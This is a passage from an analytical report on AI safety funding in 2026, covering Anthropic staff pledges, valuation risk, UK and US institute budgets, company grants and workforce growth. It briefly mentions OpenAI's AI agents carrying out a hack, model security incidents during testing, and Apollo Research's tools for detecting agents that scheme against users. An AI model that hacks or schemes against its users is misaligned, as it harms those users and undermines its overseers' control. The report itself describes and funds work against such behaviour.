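Very little of this money has moved. Most staff can't sell or donate the bulk of their shares for up to 180 days after the listing, which means waiting until spring 2027. The founders' shares are restricted for up to a year, though some become available after about six months. Staff can also put shares into a donor-advised fund, an account from which the donor later recommends grants to charities. These accounts have no minimum annual payout, so a donation into one in 2027 might not reach a safety organisation for years.

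There seem to be no public reports of founders or staff making large gifts to AI safety since the listing. The only planned founder gift Pollard describes is for a government savings scheme for children. The US Treasury Secretary said at least one founder would donate to it within weeks.

Anthropic itself promised $50 million to nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area shortly before it listed, and the first $500,000 went to a food bank and other local charities. It also gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. That donation would count as AI governance funding under a broad definition, but it is company money spent on politics, so it doesn't show what staff will do with their own shares.

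Some of the staff's money seems likely to reach AI safety, because many early employees came from the safety community or from effective altruism, and Smith describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic's executives. But effective altruists also give heavily to global health and animal welfare, and charities in both areas are preparing for the same donors. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* points out that employees could also keep the money.

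The relationship between Anthropic and the safety community has also worsened. Nolan (2026) reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that several prominent safety researchers broke with the company in the months before it listed, and that more than 100 people protested outside its offices on the first day of trading. Anthropic staff may be reluctant to fund organisations that want to stop their employer's main work, and some organisations won't take their money. Astralis, for example, refuses donations from the major AI companies and their employees.

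The amount that reaches AI safety depends on the share price, how fast donors spend and how much of it they give to this cause. The staff's shares and the company's match come to about 800 million shares. The following table assumes that donors spend 10% of their value each year:

| Share price | Value of staff pledges and match | Spending per year | AI safety, at 5% of spending | AI safety, at 20% of spending |
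| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $95 | $76 billion | $7.6 billion | $380 million | $1,520 million |
| $47.50 | $38 billion | $3.8 billion | $190 million | $760 million |
| $23.75 | $19 billion | $1.9 billion | $95 million | $380 million |

The 5% and 20% are guesses. A drop from 20% to 5% in the percentage donors give to AI safety would reduce funding as much as a three-quarters fall in Anthropic's share price. That percentage may be more uncertain than the share price, which people watch to predict safety funding.

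### If AI valuations fall

AI safety already lost one major donor when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. The FTX Future Fund, which drew on the exchange's money, had given about $32 million to AI safety projects between February and August that year. Many grantees had to return money they had received after early August. Pollard quotes the head of an animal welfare charity who says that effective altruists have since learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder, but there is little sign of that in the figures for AI safety.

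A new concern is that AI safety organisations will depend on the success of the companies they are supposed to scrutinise. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) argued that independent scrutiny is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Stan's example is Redwood Research, a Coefficient grantee that OpenAI brought in to help investigate a hack by its own AI agents. On this argument, if AI shares collapsed, funding for such investigations would collapse too.

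Nolan reported on November 28 that Anthropic's value had slipped from about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day of trading towards $1 trillion. If that value uses the same share count as the $1.5 trillion valuation at the listing price, $1 trillion would mean a share price of about $55, a fall of more than a third in the five days since Canelakes's figure, but the share counts may differ. At $55, the founders' pledge would be worth about $74 billion instead of $112 billion.

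Stan's argument applies better to future funding than to the money organisations receive now. Most of Coefficient's money comes from Moskovitz and Tuna, and Moskovitz made his fortune from Facebook and the software company Asana. The couple were also early investors in Anthropic, but Pollard reports that they moved that stake to an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. The transfer removes a personal conflict of interest, though the amount available for charity still rises and falls with Anthropic's value. Coefficient has said that, by default, it will donate its shares in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that its work on AI policy doesn't depend on those shares.

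The OpenAI Foundation is more directly exposed because its wealth is a 26% stake in OpenAI. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Bradley Olson, 2026) valued the stake at about $130 billion. Manifund expects the foundation to give $250 million to AI resilience in 2026, which is about 0.2% of that. The foundation's spending decisions therefore matter far more than OpenAI's exact value. It could lose half its wealth and still afford the same grants, as long as it could sell some shares.

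A crash could still hurt organisations that receive no money from AI companies' shareholders. Coefficient is expanding its grantees now partly because it expects other donors to arrive later. If they don't, Coefficient would have to keep funding the larger field itself or let some of it shrink. Multi-year grants would delay the fall in grantees' income. With two equal instalments per grant, Coefficient could cut its commitments from $1 billion in 2026 back to $351 million in 2027, and grantees would still receive $676 million in 2027, before their income fell by almost half in 2028.

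If falling valuations reduced funding, the harm would depend on why they fell. If they fell because AI progress had stalled, safety researchers would probably have more time, and a smaller budget would do less harm. If they fell because of high interest rates or trouble at a chipmaker while the models kept improving, the field would lose money as its need for it grew.

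## Government and company funding

Government funding doesn't rise and fall with AI companies' share prices, but it is far smaller than philanthropic funding. The British and American AI institutes have about $90 million a year between them, less than a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. AI companies have promised outside researchers much more, but mostly in computing power rather than money.

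### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain set up its institute shortly before the AI safety summit that it hosted in November 2023. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and DSIT gave it £66 million for the 2025/26 financial year. In June 2025 the government's Spending Review, which sets budgets several years ahead, promised it another £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. DSIT (2025) later published the yearly amounts, along with those for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research in many fields:

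| Financial year | AI Security Institute | ARIA, all fields |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2025/26 | £66 million | £184 million |
| 2026/27 | £60 million | £220 million |
| 2027/28 | £60 million | £300 million |
| 2028/29 | £60 million | £300 million |
| 2029/30 | £60 million | £400 million |

On this plan, the institute's budget falls by 9% and then stays the same for three years. With inflation at 2%, £60 million in 2029/30 would buy about 6% less than in 2026/27. If the AI safety workforce grows by 25% a year, it will nearly double over those three years, so the institute's budget would roughly halve relative to the size of the field. DSIT said the funding would maintain current operations. DSIT's total research budget was growing faster than inflation and ARIA's was due to more than double, so general austerity wasn't the reason for the institute's smaller budget.

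A year later, in October 2026, the government changed the plan. It promised the institute an additional £120 million, and £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. These sums were part of a larger package, which HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presented mainly as a way to spread the benefits of AI and help British AI firms grow. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) totalled the listed items at £621 million, two-thirds of it for security.

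The extra £120 million is half the size of the Spending Review's £240 million. Its effect depends on how quickly the institute can spend it. Spread evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, it would raise the budget to £100 million a year. If the institute had to spend it all in one year, the budget would rise to £180 million and then fall back to £60 million, which would be a poor basis for hiring permanent staff.

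The timing suggests that the government was reacting to security incidents that involved OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing. Hürriyet Daily News reported that these incidents had put governments under pressure to act. Similar incidents could lead to another increase, but without them there might not be one.

### The US center

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025, Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. Up to $10 million of that was for the center. In April 2026, members of Congress cited the same figures in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) when they asked for full funding for NIST's AI work in the following fiscal year.

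Many people in Washington seem to think $10 million is too little. In January the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House hearing that the center could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). In June, *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) set out the administration's request to raise the center's budget from $11 million to $28 million and cut NIST's laboratory funding by 14%, from $844 million to $729 million.

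A House committee unanimously advanced a separate bill that would give the center a basis in law and authorize $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored the bill, called that amount insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the center needed. He also withdrew a proposal to remove the bill's limit on how many technical experts the center could hire.

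| Step | Amount per year |
| --- | --- |
| Law for fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million |
| Administration's request for fiscal 2027 | $28 million |
| House committee's bill for fiscal 2027 to 2032 | $20 million |
| Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | $100 million |

The center can spend only the money in the first row. An authorization permits Congress to fund something, but Congress still has to provide the money in a separate spending law. Congress can also reject an administration's request. The Senate Appropriations Committee said in its summary of the 2026 law that Congress had rejected a proposed $150 million cut to NIST's research and standards work.

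By November 2026, a month into the new fiscal year, the US center's allocation was still $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That was about an eighth of the British institute's budget.

### Changes of government and mandate

The Biden administration called the American center the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration replaced "safety" with "standards and innovation", and by November 2026 its name was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

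Its purpose has changed too. The $28 million request begins with faster AI innovation, worldwide adoption of American AI and dominance over foreign competitors. It then lists tests for cyber, chemical and biological threats and analysis of Chinese models. Some of this is clearly AI safety work, but counting the whole increase as such would probably overstate the growth in safety funding.

The center has also had trouble keeping a leader. ABC News reported that one director lost the job within days of starting in April 2026. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that NIST's director would run the center temporarily. The center has stopped publishing its research, and two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked its staff to report informally to a White House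 office. Critics fear that politics could influence the center's findings, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring it more money. So far, the upheaval has affected the center's leadership and publications much more visibly than its budget.

British funding continued after a change of government. In May 2024 the Conservative government announced £8.5 million in grants for research on protecting society from AI risks. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* reported that the scheme later opened under Labour with the full amount still set aside. The Labour government then renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and kept funding it. In both countries the budget has depended less on which party governs than on whether ministers or members of Congress see AI as an urgent security problem.

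### China and other countries

Canada's and Australia's AI safety institutes support research abroad through the Alignment Project, a fund the British institute runs. In China, funding for safety research mostly goes through institutions that also do many other things. Most of the research groups that Concordia AI identified are at universities, and Shanghai AI Lab co-wrote about one in ten of the papers that Concordia tracked, according to EconoTimes. A professor's salary or a laboratory's general budget can pay for alignment research without anyone recording the money as safety funding.

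EconoTimes reports a lack of figures on funding specifically for AI safety in China. Independent researchers probably get very little. Nick Corvino, who wrote about them for the newsletter ChinaTalk, said they had "basically no money". Chinese donors gave 14.6 billion yuan to scientific research in 2023, but the data don't show how much, if any, went to AI safety.

Foreign philanthropists can't easily fund AI safety research in China. A foreign nonprofit must register an office there or work through a Chinese partner, and money for a temporary project has to pass through the partner's bank account. The rapid growth in Chinese safety papers therefore probably depends on established institutions letting their staff change topic. That can happen quickly, but it creates few jobs for people outside those institutions.

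### How much goes to outside researchers

The published budgets don't separate the British institute's spending on its own staff from its grants. McAleese's 2025 count gave the institute 75 FTEs, so its £66 million works out at £880,000 per FTE. He listed 10 FTEs at the American center, so its $10 million works out at $1 million per FTE. Salaries can't account for that much, so either McAleese's counts were too low or a large share of the money pays for computing, contractors and grants. His British count probably was too low, because the institute says it has recruited over 100 technical staff.

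Britain has announced three main grant programmes. Computer Weekly reported that the first phase of one, the £8.5 million Systemic Safety Grants, would give £4 million to about 20 projects, an average of about £200,000 each. Another, the Challenge Fund, has £5 million and a limit of £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology opened the fund in March 2025 to researchers and nonprofits anywhere in the world, and gave priority to work that wouldn't happen without the grant.

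The UK government announced in February 2026 that the Alignment Project had over £27 million available for 60 projects in eight countries (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). Individual grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000. Recipients can also get computing power, advice from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment researchers, and investment if their work has commercial potential.

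Some of the £27 million came from companies and philanthropic funders. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth, and the other backers include Microsoft, Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. The last two also appear in Manifund's table of philanthropic funders, so adding the £27 million to that table's total would count some money twice.

The three programmes total £40.5 million, or about £35 million without OpenAI's contribution. Even if the institute had paid all of that £35 million, it would be only a little over half of one year's budget, and the grants are spread over several years. Most of the institute's money must therefore go to its own work.

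Outside researchers also can't count on another round of the Alignment Project. The February announcement said a second round would open in summer 2026. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now says that applications are closed and that a similar programme in 2026 is "unlikely", though the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

ARIA also supports safety research, though its £184 million budget for 2025/26 covers many unrelated subjects too. It is one of the Alignment Project's backers, and it joined Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences and two other funders in a 2026 call for research on what happens when many AI systems interact. According to Manifund, the call offers up to $10 million in total, with individual grants of up to $1 million over one or two years.

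### American research grants

In the US, university researchers can apply to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which has $8.75 billion for all of science in 2026. In one earlier round, the NSF awarded $10.9 million for safe AI systems. It was looking for rigorously tested automated systems with precise safety limits, which is a broader subject than catastrophic risk.

AI Forge, which the NSF and the military research agency DARPA announced in 2026, is closer to the field's main concerns. It covers interpretability, control, and robustness to deliberate attack. Staff from frontier AI companies and more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies helped choose 15 research challenges, which the organisers plan to revise every six months. According to DARPA's *AI Forge*, universities sent nearly 130 responses to the first request for information.

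According to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, each award lasts 12 months and could be worth up to $1.5 million in the first cycle, including overheads, plus computing. Each university, large or small, can submit only one proposal per cycle. This spreads the money widely, but a university with several strong safety groups has to choose between them.

The awards last twelve months, but an American PhD usually takes at least five years, so a professor can't safely take on a new student with one award alone. The lead researcher must spend at least 20% of their time on the project. Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead projects, and researchers who are neither need individual approval to take part. These terms suit established American groups that can move existing people onto a new problem. They are less likely to bring new people into the field, unless universities can rely on winning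 again.

AI Forge was also slow to start paying for research. It had 129 participating institutions in August 2026 but no active projects. Manifund reports that proposals for the second cycle were due on November 6. If the organisers made ten awards per cycle, with a cycle every six months, the programme would cost up to $30 million a year excluding computing costs, three times the American center's whole budget.

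### What companies spend on their own safety work

AI companies mostly don't publish what they spend on safety. Olson estimates that four companies employ 373 safety staff. If each costs $500,000 to $1 million a year in pay and overheads, the companies spend very roughly $190 million to $370 million a year on them. That would be two to four times the combined budgets of the British and American institutes.

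The real figure could be much higher or lower, partly because it's unclear which jobs Olson counted. The calculation also leaves out computing, which, for researchers who train and test large models, could easily cost more than their salaries.

Even if a company published its safety budget, the figure would be hard to interpret. Anthropic has said that its safety research has commercial value, and much of the work that makes a model follow instructions also makes it a better product. A company could count all of this work as safety spending, or only the work it wouldn't have done for commercial reasons. The second definition is more useful for judging whether safety work would continue through a financially bad year, but only someone inside the company could apply it.

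### Company grants to outsiders

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest AI developers, established its AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million. The forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients, which shared over $5 million. Apollo Research, for example, received money to build tools that detect when an AI agent is scheming against its users. The fund announced its latest grants in December 2025 and now appears to be winding down, according to Manifund.

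The AI Safety Fund's $10 million, spread over more than two years, is very little for an industry this rich. OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project was worth about $7.5 million, which may mean that companies now prefer to give through other bodies. The nonprofit that first ran the AI Safety Fund closed in 2025.

Several companies announced programmes of their own in 2026. In August Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered researchers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for training AI models. In September Mercor, which supplies human experts to AI developers, committed $5 million to researchers in the US and UK. In October NVIDIA promised British researchers computing "valued at $250 million" over five years, for work on the safety and security of AI agents. OpenAI and Anthropic together promised the UK's new biosecurity lab up to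 £200 million "in resources".

| Programme | Size | What recipients get |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million | Grants |
| OpenAI's part of the Alignment Project | £5.6 million | Grants, through the fund |
| Multi-agent research call | Up to $10 million, shared with ARIA and nonprofits | Grants |
| Thinking Machines | Up to $50,000 per project | Credits for its own service |
| Mercor | $5 million | Researchers' pay, model access, conference costs, experts' time |
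| NVIDIA | $250 million over five years | Computing |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, for the biosecurity lab | Up to £200 million | "Resources" |

Excluding Thinking Machines, which set no total, these come to about $550 million. NVIDIA's computing and the "resources" for the biosecurity lab make up more than 90% of that. The grants and Mercor's programme total about $33 million over three years, some of it from ARIA and philanthropists.

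Funding terms often reflect the donor's business. Thinking Machines, which had recently released two models that anyone can download and modify, funds safety research on such models. One suggested topic is how to build safeguards that survive further training. This is a real problem, and good research on it would also help the company justify releasing its models this way. Mercor excludes startups that sell AI training data, which would include its competitors.

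A more serious concern is that OpenAI and Anthropic are giving money or resources to projects connected with a government that also tests their models. The amounts for the Alignment Project are small, and they go to outside researchers rather than the people who run the tests. The £200 million for the biosecurity lab is twice what the government is contributing. If the lab came to depend on those resources, its staff might find it harder to criticise the companies that supply them.

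### Why donated computing isn't the same as cash

The donor usually sets the value of donated computing. NVIDIA makes the chips it would lend or give, so computing "valued at $250 million" might cost the company much less. Computing also tends to get cheaper, so if NVIDIA used 2026 prices for all five years, researchers could probably buy the later years' share for less than its stated value.

Computing credits can't pay salaries either. Suppose a research group chooses to spend $800,000 of its $1 million annual budget on staff and $200,000 on computing. With another $1 million in cash, it could double in size. With $1 million in credits instead, it could move the $200,000 into salaries and expand its staff by a quarter. At the same computing spending per person, the larger group would use about $250,000 of the credits, leaving about $750,000 for experiments it hadn't considered worth paying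 for.

Those extra experiments might still be valuable. Some safety research needs large models and many training runs, which universities can rarely afford, and the group in the example might have planned small experiments only because it had so little money. Obernolte has warned that advanced AI research could become confined to large companies because only they have enough computing power. Congress provided $30 million in 2026 for a US government pilot programme that shares computing power with academics, but the programme supports all kinds of AI research.

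Credits also restrict which tools researchers can use. A group with Tinker credits has to run its experiments on the models Tinker offers, and may become a paying customer once the credits run out. With cash, the group could choose the best model for the experiment, or switch if a better one came out halfway through.

NVIDIA values the computing it has promised at $50 million a year. From January 2027, MATS will give each fellow $2,000 a week for computing. At that rate, $50 million would supply about 480 researchers all year round, compared with the 604 technical FTEs on McAleese's worldwide list. Britain will probably have too few researchers to use all of NVIDIA's computing, unless their experiments cost much more than those of MATS fellows.

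## How far money turns into researchers

Coefficient Giving doubled its AI safety commitments in 2025 and was on course to almost triple them in 2026, while estimates of workforce growth range from 21% to 40% a year. Part of the gap is due to timing, because the workforce estimates stop in September 2025, before the largest grants went out. People hired with money committed in August 2026 may not start work until 2027. But the plans for those grants suggest that the workforce will keep growing more slowly than the funding.

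### Dollars per worker

The funders that Manifund lists gave $566 million in 2025, or about $515,000 per worker using McAleese's figure of 1,100 FTEs. They expect to give $1.85 billion in 2026, which would be $1.35 million per worker if the workforce grew by 25% that year. To keep the ratio at its 2025 level, the field would have needed about 3,600 people.

Funding per worker is a poor measure of what a worker costs. The totals count multi-year grants in full. Some grants pay for policy campaigns or conferences, which need few permanent staff. Others go to academics, students and independent researchers whom McAleese didn't count. If 2,000 people had shared the 2025 money, it would have come to $283,000 each.

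Another error makes the figure too low. About 240 of McAleese's 1,100 FTEs work for AI companies or for the British, American and European government bodies, which pay their own staff. Excluding them raises the 2025 figure to about $660,000.

The increase from 2025 to 2026 should be more reliable than either year's figure, since most of these errors affect both years. Multi-year grants are the exception. Coefficient Giving says most of the grants over $20 million it has ever made for global catastrophic risks date from 2026, so some of the apparent jump in spending per worker is money for 2027 and 2028.

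### Three large grants

Coefficient's largest AI safety grant went to Resolution, a nonprofit that launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent. Geoffrey Irving, previously chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, leads it. Resolution combines theory with experiments to look for reasons to be confident that a system will stay aligned in situations its developers can't test. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of the money is unconditional. The other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing Resolution needs.

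At launch, Resolution aimed to have 40 to 80 full-time-equivalent staff within two years. Suppose it grows steadily from 10 people to 60 over those two years, then stays at 60 for a third. That makes 130 person-years. At $500,000 per person per year for pay and overheads, staff would cost $65 million. This would leave $43 million of the unconditional money, or $95 million of the full $160 million grant, for computing and the small grants Resolution plans to make. The $500,000 is a guess, but staff could easily account for less than half of the full grant.

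Redwood Research, which works on AI control, is getting more than $70 million over two years, about twice an earlier $36 million grant reported by Stan. McAleese put Redwood at 10 FTEs in 2025, so $35 million a year would be $3.5 million per FTE. Either Redwood plans to become several times larger, or much of the money is for computing.

Epoch AI's $68 million over three years looks more like funding for staff. Coefficient Giving says the grant is more than double what it gave Epoch over the previous four years, so its average annual support has risen from less than $8.5 million to about $22.7 million, or at least 2.7-fold. Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity over the same period. If that means tripling its staff from the 25 in McAleese's count to 75, the grant comes to about $300,000 per person per year, slightly below the old maximum of $340,000.

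| Recipient | Money | Staff in 2025 | Plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resolution | $108 million, plus $52 million with conditions | Did not yet exist | 40 to 80 FTEs within two years of launch |
| Redwood Research | Over $70 million for two years | 10 | Scale up its work |
| Epoch AI | $68 million for three years | 25 | Roughly triple its capacity |

If Redwood also triples its staff, the three organisations will create roughly 110 to 150 jobs with $298 million. At that rate, Coefficient's $1 billion for 2026 would create 370 to 500 jobs over two or three years, or at most 250 a year. Growth of 25% would add 275 people to McAleese's 1,100 in one year. So if Coefficient's other grants resemble these three, even tripling its giving might only keep the workforce growing at about its recent rate. Grants to training programmes probably bring in more people per dollar, and other funders will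 add jobs too.

### Salaries and computing

Coefficient encourages its grantees to ask for larger computing budgets and higher salaries, so that they can compete for the best people. Both reduce the number of people a grant can pay for.

Suppose an organisation employs 20 people at a cost of $300,000 each per year and spends another $1 million a year on computing. A funder doubles its budget from $7 million to $14 million. The organisation raises pay and overheads per person by 30% and quadruples its computing budget to $4 million. The remaining $10 million pays for about 26 people, so doubling the budget increases the staff by less than a third.

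Resolution says it pays well above what nonprofits and universities normally do, though it won't match the shares that frontier AI companies offer. The extra pay may still be worth it, since it could persuade someone to leave one of those companies or keep a good researcher from joining one. But if several nonprofits are bidding for the same few senior researchers, higher pay mostly decides which nonprofit hires each person.

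### What hiring has followed so far

Most of the published evidence consists of plans. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), a January announcement, set out a plan to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year. The money was also meant to fund a technical governance team, a programme for at least 20 fellows a year and a third annual workshop. FAR.AI's staff list in January 2027 will show whether the research team doubled.

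Resolution's conditional $52 million will also provide some evidence, since the group may not receive the full amount if it can't find suitable people. But its headcount will overstate how much the field has grown. All seven of its named founders already worked in AI safety, three at the UK AI Security Institute and four at the nonprofit Timaeus. Resolution adds to the workforce only if people new to the field fill the jobs they left, or if it later recruits from outside the field.

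Resolution doesn't plan to hire or train people who still need substantial mentoring, and it acknowledges that this may reduce opportunities for them. Its growth could therefore worsen the shortage of supervisors elsewhere, at least for a while. It is talking with organisations that focus more on training about ways to create jobs for younger researchers.

### Too few grantmakers

Grantmakers have to decide who gets this money before it can pay researchers. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. He spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it. Including programme leaders, advisers and people in related jobs raises the figure to between 70 and 90.

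With 30 to 60 grantmakers, the $566 million for 2025 is $9 million to $19 million each. If their number didn't change, they would have to handle $31 million to $62 million each in 2026. That is consistent with what Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, told new recruits, as quoted in 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. He said a new AI grantmaker would probably move over $30 million in the first year, and plausibly over $100 million. Without that grantmaker, he said, the money would usually sit in an account for another year.

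Hazell, who spent two and a half years on Coefficient's AI governance team, regularly saw plausibly fundable proposals get rejected or wait too long because nobody had time to evaluate them. Coefficient also paused an open call for governance proposals, partly to give staff more time to look for projects themselves. Hazell argues that more grantmakers would also bring in more money, because donors give more readily when someone they trust can find and check the projects.

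Nearly all of this evidence comes from funders or people close to them. Hazell was moving to another funder, Astralis, when he wrote, and 80,000 Hours discloses that Coefficient is its main funder. They know how much work goes undone, but they also want more applicants. Favaloro, then a grantmaker at Coefficient, had earlier agreed that a lack of grantmakers had held back technical safety funding. But he also said that when his team looked for what it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start.

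Funders have been hiring quickly. Longview Philanthropy went from 4 grantmakers to 10 in a year, and Coefficient's technical safety team tripled. Those growth rates are close to the growth in funding, so funding per grantmaker may be rising more slowly than total funding. But teams made up mostly of new hires have few experienced members to train them.

Few qualified people want to be full-time grantmakers. This makes it hard for understaffed funders to follow one critic's advice to hire more people, and to pay headhunters if they don't have time to recruit. Young applicants are plentiful, but people who can manage others and design a funding programme are much harder to find. Experience isn't always necessary, though, since Coefficient gave Hazell his first full-time job in AI safety after graduate school.

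Funders also compete for staff with the organisations they fund. *Building the Talent Market to Meet New Philanthropic Ambitions* (Sharp, December 2026) describes donors with AI wealth recruiting skilled people from nonprofits that can't match their pay. It covers philanthropy in general, but AI safety has the same problem on a smaller scale. Going from 45 grantmakers to 90 would take only about 4% of the workforce McAleese estimated, but many of the new grantmakers could otherwise lead research teams or start organisations.

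The shortage of grantmakers affects which organisations grow. One $160 million grant takes much less staff time than 160 grants of $1 million, so overworked grantmakers have a reason to favour large grants for established people over the small grants that newcomers are more likely to need.

### Founders and operations staff

New organisations could absorb a lot of money, but they need founders. Resolution says a shortage of experienced researchers for founding teams is one obstacle to spending the available funding, and acknowledges that it may be recruiting the same people. Hazell thinks founding and expanding ambitious organisations is probably even more neglected than grantmaking.

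Weak incentives may discourage people from founding AI safety organisations. In most fields, running an organisation brings more status and money than working in one, but AI safety founders often get little extra reward for taking on more risk and responsibility than researchers. Funders and incubators also tend to look for a record of research, which excludes people who might be better at management. Nobody has published figures on how many capable founders apply for funding and fail to get it.

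Existing organisations need managers and administrators before they can grow much. They can recruit finance and legal staff from outside the field, because those jobs need little knowledge of AI safety. Running a fellowship or managing researchers' careers usually requires more of it, so employers look for people already in the community, few of whom have senior experience. A good head of operations might allow an organisation to hire several more researchers. If the post stays empty, a grant for those researchers may go unspent, or the director may have to do the hiring and payroll instead of research.

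### Why money now may be worth more than money later

Coefficient argues that a dollar now is worth more to organisations than a dollar in two years. This argument is strongest if organisations can't grow faster than a certain rate, however much money they have.

Suppose an organisation with 20 staff can grow by at most 50% a year without its management breaking down. If it gets funding to expand now, it will have 20, 30, 45 and about 67 staff over the next four years, a total of 162 person-years. If the funding arrives in two years, it will have 20 staff for three years and 30 in the fourth, a total of 90 person-years. Doubling the late grant wouldn't help, because the organisation still couldn't hire faster. If transformative AI arrived at the end of the fourth year, there would be no time left to make up the missing 72 person-years.

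This applies to staff much more than to computing. An organisation that plans to rent chips in 2028 gains little from having the cash in 2026, and may get more for its money by waiting. A firm promise of funding can also provide much of the benefit of early cash. Epoch can offer people three-year jobs because it knows the money is coming, even if Coefficient pays in instalments.

Expanding now is riskier if the money later stops. Two-year grants made in 2026 will need renewing in 2028, and by then some donors may be much poorer. If the grants were not renewed, an organisation that had tripled in size would have to dismiss people it had just trained. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked about five people how likely frontier AI companies were to lose roughly 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One of them reported that Claude had said 10% and thought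 the chance might be higher.

If the most powerful systems are decades away, the case for spending now is even weaker. Coefficient thinks most of its work is worth doing even then, but slower growth would give new staff more time to learn from experienced colleagues, and funders more time to find out which organisations do good work.

### Faster approvals, incubators and shared evaluators

Coefficient now makes grant decisions faster. Investigations are shorter, and a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Resolution's grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation. Speed matters most for founders with other offers. 80,000 Hours describes two researchers who left a major AI company and might well have taken other jobs if Coefficient had been slower to fund their new organisation. But faster decisions also leave less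 time to find a project's flaws, and 80,000 Hours warns that other funders may already have rejected a proposal for good reasons.

In September 2026, Coefficient Giving launched a search for people to start ambitious organisations. *Project Tailwind* appeals to potential founders with the line "There are critical, unsolved problems that no one owns." Coefficient thinks many employees of frontier AI companies could do more good by starting their own projects. Founders who had been working on capabilities would add to the safety workforce immediately, while those from a company's safety team would initially just be moving within the field, as happened with Resolution.

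Several incubators also help people start organisations, including Catalyze Impact, Seldon Lab and programmes at Constellation and BlueDot. In *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Chen introduced Surplus, another incubator, for software projects in AI safety and effective altruism. Founders who can build software with AI tools may need fewer employees, so an incubator could produce useful projects without creating many jobs.

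Other efforts aim to make better use of scarce grantmakers. Lightcone Commons lets donors share evaluators and split the cost of a project without committing money in advance. A new donor can therefore give without first hiring a team, but the platform still needs good evaluators. BlueDot may help train more. *What's wrong with grantmaking*, a July 2026 post, mentions a BlueDot course in AI safety grantmaking that was then in development.

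Most of these efforts are too recent to judge. A new organisation might take a year to hire its first ten people, and Project Tailwind is only three months old.

### Whether money or people is scarcer

Hazell thinks money could one day become the main constraint but that the field is "currently far from that world". Coefficient agrees that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and says staff time is the main limit on its own impact.

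Some graduates of training programmes can't find a job, and a good applicant for a small grant can go unfunded because the funder has too few grantmakers to read the proposal, even if it has plenty of money. The field most lacks experienced people who can lead projects, supervise others or judge proposals. More money won't produce many of them quickly, but it could attract some from other fields and pay for jobs in which junior people gain experience.

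Chen estimated in Manifund's *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025) that the world was spending 100 to 1,000 times as much on AI as on AI safety, and that nonprofits were spending about $10 billion a year on climate change. At $515,000 per worker, $10 billion would pay for over 19,000 people, almost 18 times McAleese's count. The workforce would take about 13 years to reach that size if it grew by 25% a year, or between eight and nine years if it grew by 40%. With that much money, hiring would limit the field long before a shortage of useful research topics did.

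That calculation assumes that most of the money pays people. Resolution expects most of its impact to come from automating research, which means paying for a lot of AI use. If its first projects succeed, it wants to be ready to raise at least ten times its original target of $100 million to $150 million. A single organisation could then spend over $1 billion, about what Coefficient expects to commit to the whole field in 2026, without needing ten times as many researchers. Money would again be scarcer than researchers if AI systems could do enough of the work.

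## AI tools and the output of each researcher

Headcount measures research capacity well only while the average researcher's output stays about the same. AI tools could raise that output faster than the field can recruit, and headcount would then miss most of the growth.

Effective research labour combines the two:

E = N × a

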